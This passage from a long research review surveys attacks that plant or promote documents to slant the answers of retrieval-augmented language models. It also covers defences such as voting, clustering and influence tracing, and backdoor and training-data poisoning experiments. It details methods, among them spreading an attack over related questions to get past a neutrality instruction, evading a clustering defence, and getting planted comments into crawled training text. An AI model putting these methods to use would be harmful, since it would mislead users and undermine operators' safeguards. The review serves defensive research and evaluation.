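| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7% | 0.48 | 10.0% | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 13B | 41.7% | 0.55 | 6.7% | 0.06 |

The attack clearly had an effect, although the test covered only 30 topics, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. It was weaker against a newer retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, where 30% to 40% of answers moved towards the target. Across four retrievers, the attack moved an average of 43% of Llama 3's answers when the surrogate was trained to imitate the retriever, compared with 31% when it was not.

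The abstract reports an average shift of 50% in the answers' opinions. The results by subject area average 0.50, but on a scale from 0 to 2, so the average shift is a quarter of the scale. This is equivalent to moving half of the answers by one step, for example from opposed to neutral.

Some answers moved away from the stance the attack promoted, though Chen and colleagues don't count them. In the attack aimed at support with Llama 3 and the Co-Condenser retriever, 13 of the 30 answers moved towards support, which alone should have added at least 13 points to the total score. The total rose by only nine, so other answers must have moved towards opposition by at least four points combined. The researchers attribute some of these reversals to randomness in the models' replies.

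Promoting existing documents worked almost as well as writing new ones. Chen and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to plant extreme passages for one side, which moved 57% of Llama 3's answers towards support and 67% towards opposition. FlippedRAG, which promotes existing documents, moved 53% in each direction, though another table in the paper gives 63% for support.

### From one question to a whole topic

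FlippedRAG targets one question at a time. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to shift the answers to many questions about the same topic. GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions for each ProCon topic. On the topic of whether binge-watching is good for you, one question was whether it is addictive or relaxing.

A language model then listed the main points raised by the questions and worked them into five documents on the chosen side, altering up to about a fifth of the text. The researchers also added a ten-token string, optimised with a public ranking model to suit all the questions at once. They chose the five documents least relevant to the questions, to make the test harder. The model's edits may have made these documents inaccurate.

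Topic-FlipRAG also reports average stance variation, but defines it as the absolute change in score, so a move in either direction counts. With Contriever as the retriever, the average was 0.24 to 0.25 without an attack and 0.48 to 0.50 with one, a net increase of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 2. With two other retrievers, the net increase was 0.18 to 0.23.

About half of the movement would therefore have happened anyway. Subtracting the baseline removes this ordinary variation but doesn't establish that the remaining movement was in the direction the attacker wanted. For binge-watching, Gong and colleagues do show that most answers took the attacker's target stance, whether supportive or opposed. But their averages can't be compared directly with FlippedRAG's, because movements in opposite directions cancel out in FlippedRAG's.

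### Attacking the questions around a topic

An operator might notice an attack on a sensitive topic, or instruct the system to stay neutral on it, so *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the attack over related questions. To persuade people that AI stocks are in a bubble, for example, an attacker could slant answers about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. Each answer may look reasonable, but together they favour one view of the main topic.

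The researchers tested 40 main topics, averaging 146 questions each, and could plant only ten documents per topic. They linked questions that brought up similar search results or that a language model classified as logically related. A model then wrote a persuasive passage for a central group of questions and tested it on a surrogate system. If the passage worked, the model extended it to a neighbouring group and kept the extension only if the passage still worked. Finally, it edited the passage to rank higher in searches.

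With Llama 3.1 8B and the BGE retriever, attacks aimed at support moved 27.1% of answers in that direction, and attacks aimed at opposition moved 32.5%. Ten documents therefore shifted roughly 40 to 50 answers per topic. With the stronger Qwen3-Embedding retriever, the figures were 12.1% and 13.7%.

Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers change when the same questions are asked again without an attack, but one of their comparisons indicates roughly how many might. When they used PoisonedRAG to promote support with Qwen3-Embedding as the retriever, the planted documents reached the model for only 0.8% of questions, yet 4.5% of answers moved towards the target. Most of that movement can't have come from the planted text, so DiscourseFlip's real effect with this retriever may be nearer 8 percentage points than 12.

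The test system was also unusually easy to influence, because its prompt told the model to treat retrieved text as the absolute truth and both answering models had been altered to stop them from refusing requests. But spreading the attack did get around a safeguard. When the researchers told the system to stay neutral on the main topic, DiscourseFlip still moved about 60% as many answers as before.

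### Effects on readers

Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment with 81 college students in three groups. The reported percentages imply that each group had 27 students. Group A used a clean question-answering system, and groups B and C used one that DiscourseFlip had manipulated. The target topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James.

Students in groups A and B rated their opinion of each topic on a seven-point scale, had four rounds of questions and answers about it, and then rated their opinion again. Group A's opinions stayed largely stable. In group B, 51.85% of students moved towards the attacker's side. The average shift was 22.57% of the scale for Biden and 23.72% for James, or about 1.4 points. The paper doesn't specify whether these averages include students who didn't move.

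Group C didn't rate their own opinions. They judged whether the answers were normal or showed signs of deliberate manipulation, with these results:

| Group C's judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the target topic | 22.22% | 7.41% |
| Manipulation of something else | 51.86% | 40.73% |
| No manipulation | 25.93% | 51.85% |

Few students identified the target, about six of 27 for Biden and two of 27 for James. Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack was largely imperceptible, but 74% of the group suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, and 48% in those about James. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers had asked the students to look for manipulation, and no group did the same task with a clean system to show how many would suspect ordinary answers. The study also can't show whether people who notice an attack are still influenced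 by it, because no student both looked for manipulation and reported a change of opinion.

Chen and colleagues gave 27 people a clean system and another 27 a manipulated one, then asked for their opinions on a scale from 1 to 7. When the attack promoted opposition to medical aid in dying, average support was 2.66 in the manipulated group and 4.70 in the clean group. The differences were smaller when it promoted opposition to corporate income tax (2.70 against 3.59) and support for genetically modified organisms (5.55 against 4.88). All three differences were statistically significant.

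In the Topic-FlipRAG experiment, Gong and colleagues had 54 students use either a clean or a manipulated system. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for people becoming vegetarian was 0.45 with the clean system and 0.61 with the manipulated one. For colonising space, where the attack promoted opposition, average support was 0.76 with the clean system and 0.59 with the manipulated one.

These two experiments measured opinions only after people had used the system, so the groups may have differed from the start. DiscourseFlip's ratings before and after use are better evidence that opinions changed. All three experiments measured opinions soon after use, so they don't show whether the effect lasted.

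### Misleading without a false sentence

These attacks can change people's factual beliefs even when the question is a matter of opinion. Suppose an attacker promotes three accurate documents that set out France's case in its dispute with Italy over the border at Mont Blanc's summit, and a chatbot summarises them correctly. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence of the summary, but a reader who had never heard of the dispute might conclude that the border is undisputed.

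That conclusion is a factual error, even though the chatbot never stated it. If the chatbot had written that all sources agree, a checker could have searched the collection and found the Italian documents, but checking each sentence against its source won't show that the chatbot left out the Italian case. True statements about a different case also misled models in the MisleadQA tests, but there the tester could find the mistake by comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

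Of the three attacks, FlippedRAG comes closest to this situation because it leaves the documents' arguments unchanged. The documents were real, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the claims in them were accurate. DiscourseFlip is a weaker example. Gong and colleagues describe its passages as drawing on factual evidence, but they told the model to replace neutral verbs with absolute ones, such as "affects" with "dictates". That can easily make a true sentence false, and a fact-checker might catch the error.

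### The problem of a neutral baseline

A researcher needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be to say that an attack has made an answer biased. All three studies instead use the system's answer before the attack as the baseline. This shows whether the altered documents changed the answer, but the earlier answer may not have been neutral. In one FlippedRAG example, the system strongly opposed corporal punishment in schools before the attack and supported it afterwards. Someone who favours corporal punishment could call both answers slanted.

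One possible standard is to give each side equal space. This works reasonably well when a dispute is mainly about values, but it is misleading when nearly all the evidence supports one side. Another is to represent each side in proportion to its share of the documents in the collection. This favours whichever side publishes more, and an attacker can change the proportion by publishing. A third is to follow the balance of expert opinion, but many contested questions depend on values that experts have no special authority to settle. Even with an agreed standard and a balanced set of documents, a model might favour one side because of a bias it learned in training.

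Whether an attack appears harmful can depend on the standard used to judge the answers. FlippedRAG counts a change from opposed to neutral as a successful manipulation in its success rate, but that change makes the answer fairer if the standard is equal space for each side.

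## Tests of defences against false documents

Defences are easier to test on questions with one right answer, because researchers can plant false documents, switch on the defence and count the wrong answers that remain. Deciding what the defence should look for is harder. Filters built to catch instructions miss most false claims because these contain no commands.

Most defences therefore compare the retrieved passages with one another. Some select the answer that most passages support, on the assumption that agreement is a sign of truth. Others treat agreement as a sign of an attack, because attackers often plant several texts that repeat the same claim.

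### Counting votes

A voting defence has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, rather than from all of them in one context, and returns the most common answer. Suppose a search returns ten passages about Mont Blanc, of which seven give its height as 4,800 metres, one gives 5,100, and two don't mention it. The defence returns 4,800 metres.

An attacker who can replace passages does the most damage by replacing those that support the true answer with ones that support the leading false answer. Each replacement then narrows the lead by two votes. Two replaced passages leave at worst 5 votes to 3, so the true answer wins whatever the planted passages contain. Three leave 4 to 4, so the guarantee fails. In general, if a passages support the true answer and b support the leading false one, the answer is safe against t replacements when

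a − t > b + t

which means that t must be less than (a − b)/2, or 3 in this example.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, use this kind of vote to introduce their proofs. In their main setting, the attacker adds passages instead of choosing which ones to replace, so each planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. The true answer is safe if it leads among the remaining honest passages by more votes than there are planted passages. If the two lowest-ranked passages are the ones that don't mention the height, three planted passages push out those two and one other, and the true answer still wins, at worst by 6 votes to 4.

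The most important assumption behind voting defences is that honest passages containing the answer outnumber the planted ones. Honest passages that don't mention the answer add no votes, so a majority of honest passages isn't enough. The CorruptRAG paper found that a search often returns only a few relevant passages. If only two passages support the true answer, an attacker who replaces one ties the vote. In a data void, where little reliable information exists, there may be no honest votes.

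The model must also read each passage correctly, and each passage must contain enough to answer the question. A question that combines facts from two documents may get no votes when the model reads them separately. Xiang and colleagues let the model read passages in small groups, but each group gets only one vote, which leaves fewer votes to protect the answer. The proof limits only the attacker's influence, so the vote can still return a wrong answer if enough honest pages repeat the same error.

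### Guarantees for written answers

A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but when answers are free text, a program may count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, can count keywords instead. It takes the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final reply from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

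This makes it possible to check every outcome an attacker could cause. Some keywords appear in so many honest answers that the system always keeps them, and others appear in so few that planted passages can't raise them to the threshold. The attacker controls only the keywords in between. For each question, the researchers ran the model with every combination of those keywords and recorded the worst reply, or counted the question as unprotected if there were too many combinations to check.

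On RealTime QA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38%. The undefended system answered 69% correctly without an attack but had no guarantees. The 38% is a lower bound, because a failed proof doesn't mean an attack would succeed. In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the evaluation assumed one planted passage among ten.

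Reducing passages to keywords loses detail, which matters in longer answers. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write biographies with no attack, and a second model scored them out of 100. The average score was 81.0 without a defence and 61.2 with RobustRAG's keyword method. ReliabilityRAG's own defence scored 80.1 because it lets the model read the full text of the passages it keeps.

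ReliabilityRAG also starts by getting a separate answer from each passage. A model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers. The system then looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and passes only that set to the answering model. If two sets are the same size, it uses the one with higher-ranked passages, because Shen and colleagues expect the top of the search results to be harder for attackers to reach.

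This method provably keeps all the honest passages and none of the planted ones if fewer than half are planted and the contradiction detector makes no mistakes. The proof also assumes that every planted answer contradicts every honest one and that no two honest answers contradict each other. A second proof allows for some errors but assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are planted. Under its conditions, the chance of keeping a planted passage falls exponentially as the number of passages grows.

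Those conditions are demanding. With eight honest passages, the detector's rate of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1 in 16, and with 40 it must be below 1 in 80. The detector that Shen and colleagues used classified about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores don't measure exactly the error rate that the proof limits, but they suggest that the conditions may often fail. Honest web pages also sometimes contradict each other.

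Shen and colleagues' main experiments used injected instructions. When they put an instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten passages, GPT-4o mini answered 41.0% of Natural Questions items correctly without the defence and 65.4% with it. An instruction in the top-ranked passage reduced these rates to 31.2% and 59.6%. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy only slightly, from 66.6% to 66.0%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false documents.

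Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested both systems against more planted passages. They gave each defence ten passages, of which three or five were PoisonedRAG's false documents. The table shows attack success rates averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

| Defence | GPT-4o, three planted | GPT-4o, five planted | Llama 2 13B, three planted | Llama 2 13B, five planted |
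|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |

When five of the ten passages were planted, ReliabilityRAG made GPT-4o more vulnerable than it was with no defence. Honest passages were no longer the majority, and the planted passages can form the largest consistent set because they agree with each other. The system then discards honest passages that GPT-4o might otherwise have used. RobustRAG gave GPT-4o no protection even with three planted passages, though it helped Llama considerably. Jiao and colleagues were comparing both systems with their own defence, and the two might have done better with other settings.

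### Asking the model to judge its sources

A simpler approach is to ask the model to compare the passages before it answers. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025) numbers the passages in the prompt and includes a few worked examples. In each example, the reply lists the relevant passages, then the most reliable ones, and answers only from those. The prompt defines the most reliable passage as the one that most of the others support. This informal vote also depends on most of the passages being genuine, but it comes with no guarantee.

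The researchers tested 18 models on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealTime QA. They supplied ten passages per question and corrupted the last one with either an injected instruction or a false document in the style of PoisonedRAG. The new defensive prompt raised accuracy by an average of 25.17 percentage points against injected instructions and 12.17 points against false documents. It also raised accuracy without an attack by 1.31 points, though it made the prompt and reply longer.

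The gain was larger for injected instructions mainly because they reduced accuracy more when there was no defence. On Natural Questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 23% to 51% with injected instructions and from 50% to 57% with a false document. Even with the defence, the models were slightly less accurate against injected instructions.

Results varied widely between the models in these averages. With false documents on RealTime QA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39% to 55%, and the attack success rate fell from 47% to 30%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but its attack success rate also rose, from 31% to 48%. The 70% and 48% add up to more than 100% because Wang and colleagues scored a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as a successful attack if it contained the false one, so at least 18% of the replies contained both. Some of these may have explained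 the disagreement to the user, which is arguably a good response.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and no attacker adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about it could plant several passages that support each other, or write one that claims other sources agree. Newer models may compare sources without being shown how, so the defence could help them less.

### Agreement as a warning sign

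Jiao and colleagues built GuardRAG to detect the groups of similar passages that would defeat a defence based on voting. It compares the passages' meanings using the same kind of encoder as a retriever. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted passages were more similar to one another on average than to the genuine ones.

The system retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates. It then groups similar passages, using a distance limit that it adjusts for each question. It gives each group of at least three passages a suspicion score, which is higher if the group is large, tightly packed and relevant to the question. The system deletes the group with the highest score and answers from the remaining passages.

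When five of the ten passages were planted, GuardRAG reduced the average attack success rate to 3% for GPT-4o and 5% for Llama 2 13B. Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. An attacker who divided the five planted passages into two groups with different content succeeded only 6% of the time. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less alike. This raised the success rate to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

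The defence reduces accuracy more when honest passages are similar to one another. On ordinary clean search results, the defended system answered 90% of questions correctly. When the researchers added honest passages that paraphrased one another, accuracy fell to 72%, because the system deleted an average of 3.6 passages per question. Many pages about Mont Blanc probably repeat the same few facts in similar words, so the same problem could be common for well-known subjects.

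GuardRAG also can't delete groups of fewer than three passages, so a single planted document, as used in DenialRAG and ToxicRAG, would normally get through. The defence therefore works best against attacks that plant many documents, which are also the attacks an operator is most likely to notice.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for repetition among individual words instead. Their method, TRACE, gives each token in a passage an influence score:

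Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, x is the whole text, and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The score measures how much a tiny change to xᵢ would change the probability of the phrase. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE treats them as a possible planted answer. It then repeats the calculation with those words in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

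TRACE flags suspected attacks but doesn't remove passages or fix answers, so Chen and colleagues report detection rates rather than the share of attacks that still succeed. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If an operator withheld every flagged answer, at most 12% of attacks could succeed, but users would get no answer to about one in eight clean questions.

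False alarms would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, then out of 100,000 questions TRACE would detect about 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE to select questions for further checks. It is fairly fast, at about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

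Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among genuine passages for an attack. When the researchers tested it with three models on 17 sets of clean results in which at least three passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. In most of these false alarms, TRACE had flagged the correct answer as suspicious. It isn't designed to catch a single planted document, and Chen and colleagues didn't report a test against attackers who tried to evade it.

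### Removing one passage at a time

A single false document may reveal itself through its effect on the answer. *RAGuard*, by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), has the model answer once with all five retrieved passages and then five more times, each with a different passage missing. Each passage gets the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again from the rest. It also trains the retriever to rank false passages lower, but that alone didn't stop the attacks.

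In tests on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded between 2.9% and 10.1% of the time against an ordinary retriever without the defence, and never with it. This is limited evidence for the defence, because each condition included only 33 to 190 questions that the attack could affect, so there were at most about 19 successful attacks to prevent in any condition. The planted passages were also simple rewrites of honest ones. Kumar and colleagues didn't test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who adapted to the defence, and they caution that zero successes in their tests is not a guarantee.

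In tests of the defence that removes one passage at a time, researchers planted at most one false passage among those retrieved for each question. If two passages give Mont Blanc's height as 5,100 metres, removing either one leaves the other to support the same answer, so neither stands out. GuardRAG needs at least three similar passages to work, so an attacker who planted two might get past both defences, although nobody has tested them together.

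RAGuard can also remove the best evidence. Suppose only one of five pages gives the height of an obscure peak. Leaving that page out will change the answer, whether the height is true or false. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the system may remove honest passages for this reason. They didn't measure how many clean questions it answered correctly, but they checked whether the right passage remained among the results. In the test with the most poisoning, the share of questions with the right passage in the results fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. The defence also requires six model runs to check each question's passages.

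### Rejecting lies without rejecting corrections

A defence that makes a model less likely to accept claims in documents may also make it reject true corrections. Just after Spain won the 2026 World Cup final, for example, a search might have returned one page that named Spain as champions and nine older pages that named Argentina. A majority vote among the pages would have chosen Argentina. RAGuard might have removed the new page, because the answer changes without it. A few days later, when dozens of news sites were reporting Spain's victory in similar words, GuardRAG or TRACE could have treated their agreement as a sign of an attack.

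Tests on clean questions only partly measure how often a defence rejects true information. A defence can score well on questions whose answers haven't changed, or whose sources all agree, and still reject the first page to report a real change. To measure these errors directly, researchers would need to test defences on equal numbers of true and false updates, using documents of similar length and style.

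Giving more weight to recent pages would help with the World Cup example but would also help attackers, because anyone can put a false date on a page. CorruptRAG already exploits trust in newer sources. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat both dates and search rankings as unreliable. Shen and colleagues do use rankings, since search companies have spent decades trying to stop people from manipulating them. This is reasonable for a major search engine, but much less so for a company wiki with no such protection. A high ranking also doesn't establish that a page is true, and a well-established page may be the outdated one.

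Another option is to tell the model to rely more on what it learned in training. This instruction made some models repeat far fewer false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's tests. But it would presumably lead a model trained before the final to keep naming Argentina. Training a model to follow the text it is given, as Longpre and colleagues did, risks making it repeat false statements in that text.

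Tan and colleagues tried to train models to keep a right answer when a user argued against it and to give up a wrong answer when a user corrected it. They used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better, with examples of both situations. On questions about safety, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. They report that the model also became more receptive to corrections, whereas prompting or training only for resistance didn't improve both abilities.

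This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can become harder to mislead without becoming stubborn. But the training used arguments from a user, so the benefit may not carry over to planted pages. Tan and colleagues also knew the right answers already, so they could mark the better reply. A trained model has to judge a new claim by what it already knows and how good the evidence looks. If the claim is about something that happened after training, the model's own knowledge won't help much, and an attacker can invent convincing evidence.

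## Experiments that put false claims in training data

Defences that compare retrieved passages can't help when a model has learned a false height for Mont Blanc in training, because there is no false passage to remove or outnumber with correct ones. A correct passage might still change the answer, but the model won't have one if it answers without a search.

Poisoned weights can mislead everyone who uses the model, but they give the attacker less control than a false page does. The attacker doesn't know whether the developer's filters will keep the planted text, and can't see the result until the model is released.

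Later training may weaken the effect too. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often train it further on pairs of better and worse replies. Even if these later stages never mention Mont Blanc, they change how the model answers questions, so what it learned from the planted text may no longer affect its answers.

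### Falsehoods that need a trigger

Many poisoning attacks install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests of the model's knowledge are unlikely to reveal a false answer that depends on a trigger, because the test questions won't contain it. But the attack misleads only people whose prompts contain the trigger.

In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues had an AI agent write training examples that linked a natural-sounding trigger to the false claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They mixed between 10 and 200 of these with 1,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture. With 100 planted examples, Mistral made the claim in 100% of tests that included the trigger, Llama 3.1 in 95% and Qwen 2.5 in 44%. With 10, the rates were 61%, 25% and 13%.

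Simpler triggers worked about as well, so the main advantage of the agent's examples was that they were harder to notice. In a related test that planted a restaurant recommendation, GPT-4 flagged as few as 5% to 8% of the agent's examples, compared with nearly all examples with a crude inserted keyword. The backdoor was also hard to remove. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 200 planted examples and then tried four defences. The best, further fine-tuning, reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 69%.

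This attacker needs access to a small fine-tuning set, where 100 examples make up about a tenth of the data. Someone who can only publish web pages doesn't have that access. The results also don't show whether a poisoned model would call McDonald's an AI company without the trigger, as it would have to for an attacker to change its general answers.

### The first test without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first experiment to plant untriggered false claims during pre-training and measure them separately from triggered attacks. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted documents made up 0.1% of each poisoned model's training text.

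Three of their attacks used a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger. It covered 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, in which the planted answer was always wrong. One false claim was that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

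For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one reply supporting the attacker's side and one supporting the other. The researchers planted 40 of these as short conversations that always ended with the attacker's reply, and kept the other ten for testing. They assumed the attacker wouldn't know which conversation format the developer would use later, so they wrote the planted text in the formats of five other chatbots.

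They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe, and trained them on preferred replies. The poisoned models still favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The gibberish and instruction-repeating attacks also persisted. However, the models poisoned to be unsafe were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers.

At a rate of 0.1%, each of the 100 comparisons had about a million tokens of planted text, if they shared it equally. Very few genuine documents compare Mont Blanc with Everest, so the false version probably outnumbered the true one many times over. Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked when planted text made up 0.001% of the data.

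### What a likelier reply shows

To score belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two complete replies to a question the model hadn't seen in training. The attack succeeded if

p(attacker's reply | question) > p(opposite reply | question)

Suppose a model is asked whether Everest or Mont Blanc is taller. Before poisoning, it gives "Everest is taller than Mont Blanc" a probability of 3% and the false claim that Mont Blanc is taller 1%. After poisoning, the probabilities are 2.0% and 2.1%. The attack counts as a success because the false claim is now more likely than the true one, but the model would still say something else about 96% of the time. It might give both heights correctly or say that it isn't sure.

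The score is therefore weaker evidence than a false answer that the model writes itself. A tiny lead counts the same as an overwhelming one. The model also has only two options, so a model with no information about either mountain would favour the attacker's reply about half the time. Comparing the results with those of a clean model corrects for this, but a model that had only learned to start such replies with "Mont Blanc" could still pass the test without having learned anything about height.

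In a written answer included in the paper, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and invented figures for their areas to support this. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large. The example shows that the attack can produce a fluent false answer with made-up evidence, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### How planted comments could reach a training set

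An attacker first has to get the text into the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data by editing Wikipedia. Earlier work had estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site saves the copy that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of Zhang and colleagues' training data, so these edits could account for nearly 0.3% of it.

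That estimate depends heavily on the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia provides only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open training set. The paper examines a different way to get text into training data, which is to post it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. Propaganda campaigns already use automated accounts to post the same message in many places, and some observers suspect that one of these campaigns, the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, targets language models as well as people.

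Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempted comment would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in copies of those pages with planted ones and ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3. The step that pulls plain text out of a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. This gives

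0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments or because the filters discard the whole page. The planted text itself made little difference, since pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time.

The first figure may be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites, and some sites block automated posts in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. Large AI companies may also use different crawlers and stricter filters than the developers of Dolma 3. The researchers also ruled out advertisements as a way to poison training data, because the text of ads doesn't appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

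Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. This step removed the signals that the gibberish and instruction-repeating attacks rely on, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, which includes any false claims.

The 0.13% figure can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because it is a share of the pages crawled, whereas 0.1% was a share of the training tokens. The 0.13% figure also assumes that the attacker tries every page. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, so each would be a small part of most pages, which lowers their share of tokens. But the filters also discard many pages without comments, which raises the planted share of the remaining text.

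### How much the comments changed

Graf and colleagues then trained five small models on Dolma 3 web text with known amounts of planted text. They used three product comparisons from the earlier study (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna) and the same kind of two-way score. They did not test factual errors.

Models trained without the planted text favoured the attacker's product 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations.

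| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
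| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The effect was clear in every model before fine-tuning. Afterward, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest rate, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score is based on 60 unseen questions, so a gain of two or three points amounts to one or two questions, which is weak evidence that any of the effect survived in the larger models.

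The format of the planted text mattered only after fine-tuning. Comments laid out as a chatbot conversation are easy to filter, so Graf and colleagues also tried a question-and-answer layout and plain text with no labels. At a rate of 0.1%, all three added 18 or 19 points to the largest model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the conversation layout added 2.6 points and the question-and-answer layout added 2.2, while plain text added nothing (−0.3).

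These results are less favourable to the attacker than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that the effect survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the two teams used different training sets, fine-tuning data and amounts of planted text per comparison. If the effect does fade as models grow, commercial models may be much harder to influence this way, since they are far larger and go through far more training after the first stage.

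### Mixing true and false versions of a fact

Developers also update finished models by training them further on new text, which is called continued pre-training. A model at this stage has already learned many facts, so a planted claim has to replace one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 52 well-established facts. One was that hockey players hit a puck, and the false version changed the puck to a ball.

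They wrote each fact and its false version in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. The training text consisted entirely of these passages, and they varied the share that was false, so a rate of 10% means that one in ten passages about these facts was false. In the experiments that trained models from scratch, the rate was a share of all the text on every subject, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

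When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, so an equal number of true passages offered considerable protection. At 90% and above, they gave it more than 55% of the time. The paper's abstract reports more than 55% whenever at least half the passages were false, but the detailed results don't support that.

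Churina and colleagues graded answers that the models wrote, which is better evidence than only scoring a choice between the true and false versions of a claim. But typically between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. The poisoned models also sometimes ignored requests for a particular format, so part of what the training did was damage the models more generally.

They measured the models' preferences as well, using the difference

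ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

which is negative when the model favours the false answer. The preference tended to stay level for a long time and then change abruptly. When all the passages were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each. That is fewer than 80 passages per fact, if each step used four separate passages.

Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. In most prompt experiments, by contrast, models resisted false text more on well-known subjects. The training-data experiment tested only 52 facts, so the difference could be due to which facts were chosen.

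To find where in the model the answer changed, the researchers estimated which answer each layer favoured. The shift towards the false answer was concentrated in the last layers. Copying a layer's activity from the clean model into the poisoned one restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This doesn't show that the poisoned model still stored the true fact, because the copied activity came from the clean model.

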